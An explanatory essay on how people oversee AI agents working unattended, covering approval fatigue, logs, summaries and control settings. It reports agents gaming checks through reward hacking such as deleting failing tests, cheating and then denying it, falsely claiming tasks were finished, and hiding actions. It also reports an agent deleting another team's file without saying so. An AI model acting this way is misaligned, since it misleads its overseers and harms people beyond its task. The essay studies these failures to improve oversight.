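People interrupt Claude because of something they see on the screen. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, so a developer can wait and watch. A task sent from a phone is more like the rare turns that last half an hour or longer, and few people will watch a phone for that long. A developer who interrupts 9% of turns at the desk might interrupt almost none while out. That drop would look like growing trust in Claude, or better work by Claude, even if Claude made just as many mistakes.

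Some signs of how the work is going don't reach the phone at all. At the terminal, a developer can see the same error recurring and tell that Claude is stuck. Early Dispatch users sometimes couldn't tell from the phone whether Claude was working at all. Remote Control shows more of what a person would see at the desk, but only if they open the session and read it. A useful test would compare how often the same people interrupt similar tasks from a phone and from a terminal.

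Some developers have other agents do part of the watching. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one who had agents watch for others that were "hung or stuck in place" and help them recover. This could suit someone on a train, who would hear only about the tasks that needed attention. But a stalled agent is much easier to detect than one confidently doing the wrong job, because a second agent given the same ambiguous request may misread it the same way.

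### What people miss when they approve actions

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, but most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment that swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering at least 50 prompts.

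A remote user may answer fewer prompts in a day and so suffer less from this kind of fatigue. But each prompt arrives while the user is doing something else, and they may have forgotten what Claude was working on. The testers were at least working on the task when the dangerous command appeared.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections are probably about preference rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans more carefully than commands. Asking for a plan before leaving is therefore a good use of a remote user's limited attention. However, the plan can't show whether Claude followed it. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, so they would miss any departure from it.

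Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without a close look. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Code review can't replace these checks, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database without leaving a trace in the finished code.

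Developers who knew about the dangers didn't seem to be more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The researchers recruited volunteers online and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and a few bots, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

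Prompts that don't explain what a command will do make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts human review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. At least six reports involved both problems. A prompt such as "Run python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything written in that script. A developer at a desk can open the script before answering, which is much harder from a phone.

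### Do logs and summaries help?

Users who can't watch the work can still read a record of it afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

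In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could watch, edit the plan and take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. The aquarium task went wrong in 10 of the 12 attempts. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

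In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the agent had added only two. The same mistake that spoils a task can also mislead someone who checks the record of it.

Participants also wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, much as Dispatch users do. They found the logs long and repetitive when they returned, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the important moment.

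The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants could also open the full log.

| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
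| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist with assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best but took longest. Each display was tested with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. When participants explained their mistakes, they often wrote that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this error easy because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that the agent copied the wrong price.

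For the third study, the researchers built an improved checklist that linked each requirement to the evidence in the log, and compared it with the ordinary log. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the log and 37 of 48 (77%) with the checklist. When they found an error, it took them about 230 seconds with the checklist, compared with 271 with the log.

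The improvement is even smaller than it looks, because the new display doesn't seem to have helped participants catch wrong answers. The accuracy and confidence figures together imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary log and the new display. The two extra correct verdicts came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident about it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log.

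With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real benefit. They could also redo the task themselves in a browser, which may have narrowed any difference in the results. But a Dispatch user reading a summary while waiting for a train will probably check less than someone who has agreed to spend an hour checking. A tidy phone summary may therefore make users more confident in Claude's work without helping them find its mistakes.

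Asking for a list of assumptions still seems worthwhile. Participants liked the list, and some used it to find errors. For the weekly sales report, Claude might state that it counted orders by payment date and left out refunds. The manager can judge those choices from a phone in a few seconds. But the list would leave out any assumption that Claude didn't recognize as one.

### Results that look right

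Even careful checking of a result can miss how the agent produced it. In the library job, the new version might break the test for refunds. Claude could repair the refund code or delete the test, and either way the developer's phone might show that all tests pass.

AI researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the measure of success without doing what the user wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security firm Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last, at 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the seven best models all came from those two companies.

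If the rate for Fable 5.2 applied to everyday work, a person who gave Claude 25 tasks a week would get about one dishonest result a week. The everyday rate is probably lower, because a test of cheating must give the agent a chance to cheat, and many everyday tasks don't. But a user who checks only the results wouldn't know which ones to distrust.

Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a file of about 9 GB that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The person who asked for more space would have got it, so only the other team would have noticed anything wrong.

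Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. These were the models of July, and Gray Swan's best results suggest that some newer ones cheat much less. But a low cheating rate doesn't measure whether a model is honest about cheating.

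METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of real cases called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. The list includes only known cases, not a sample of all agent use, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. It probably also undercounts concealment, because people can't report what an agent successfully hid from them.

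*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a different kind of failure. Agents had six days to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. Checking that the code ran would have revealed little wrong, and only people who knew the subject well could see that the agents hadn't answered the questions.

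In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Remote users can protect themselves by checking evidence other than the agent's own account. For the library job, that means looking at which test files changed, running the old tests against the new code, and trying one refund on the payment provider's practice server. The developer can choose these checks before leaving and, preferably, keep the old tests where Claude can't edit them.

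### How much human control is enough?

When Anthropic brought Cowork to phones in July, it promised that "the decisions still come to you". Claude asks when it reaches a choice only the user can make, and according to the announcement, "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it."

The June study partly supports this, because users made most of the planning decisions. But Claude has to decide which choices only the user can make, and in Claude Code it made most of the choices about how to do the work. Those choices can matter a great deal. A manager may not care which formula Claude uses in a spreadsheet, but will care if it leaves out refunds.

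Whether Anthropic's promise about approval holds also depends on the settings. On 22 October, Anthropic said that from the following week most of its apps would start new sessions in auto mode by default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. In auto mode, the promise holds for many large choices, and for the final result if the user reviews it, but not for every action that affects somebody else.

Approving every step may provide little oversight. In its February study, Anthropic warned lawmakers that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers that people be able to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but the independent evidence on careless approvals also suggests that approving every step adds little safety. The evidence for Anthropic's alternative is much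 weaker, especially when the person who is supposed to monitor the agent is out doing something else. Before sending an important task, the manager could start a harmless one and see how long it takes to stop it from the phone. Even a quick way to stop the agent limits damage only if someone notices the problem in time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that a person who clicks "approve" isn't necessarily overseeing anything, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's. They argue that developers should make human attention as high a priority as the agent's abilities, because at present "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a kind of work get less practice at it and gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which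 operators become less prepared to handle a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

Much of the evidence cited on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from older kinds of automation. It doesn't show that a few months of using Dispatch would make a manager worse at reading a sales report. The concern is still reasonable, because in Anthropic's data people who understood a task got better results from Claude. A manager who hasn't compiled the report for a year may no longer notice that a total is too low.

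Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at a few important points and help them catch up on what the agent has been doing. They want employers to train people to recognize fatigue, rotate oversight work and preserve the underlying skills. For a task sent from a phone, Claude could show what it has done since the user last looked before it asks for permission to email a customer. The manager could also compile the report by hand every couple of months and compare the two versions. Both steps would use some of the time that delegation saves.
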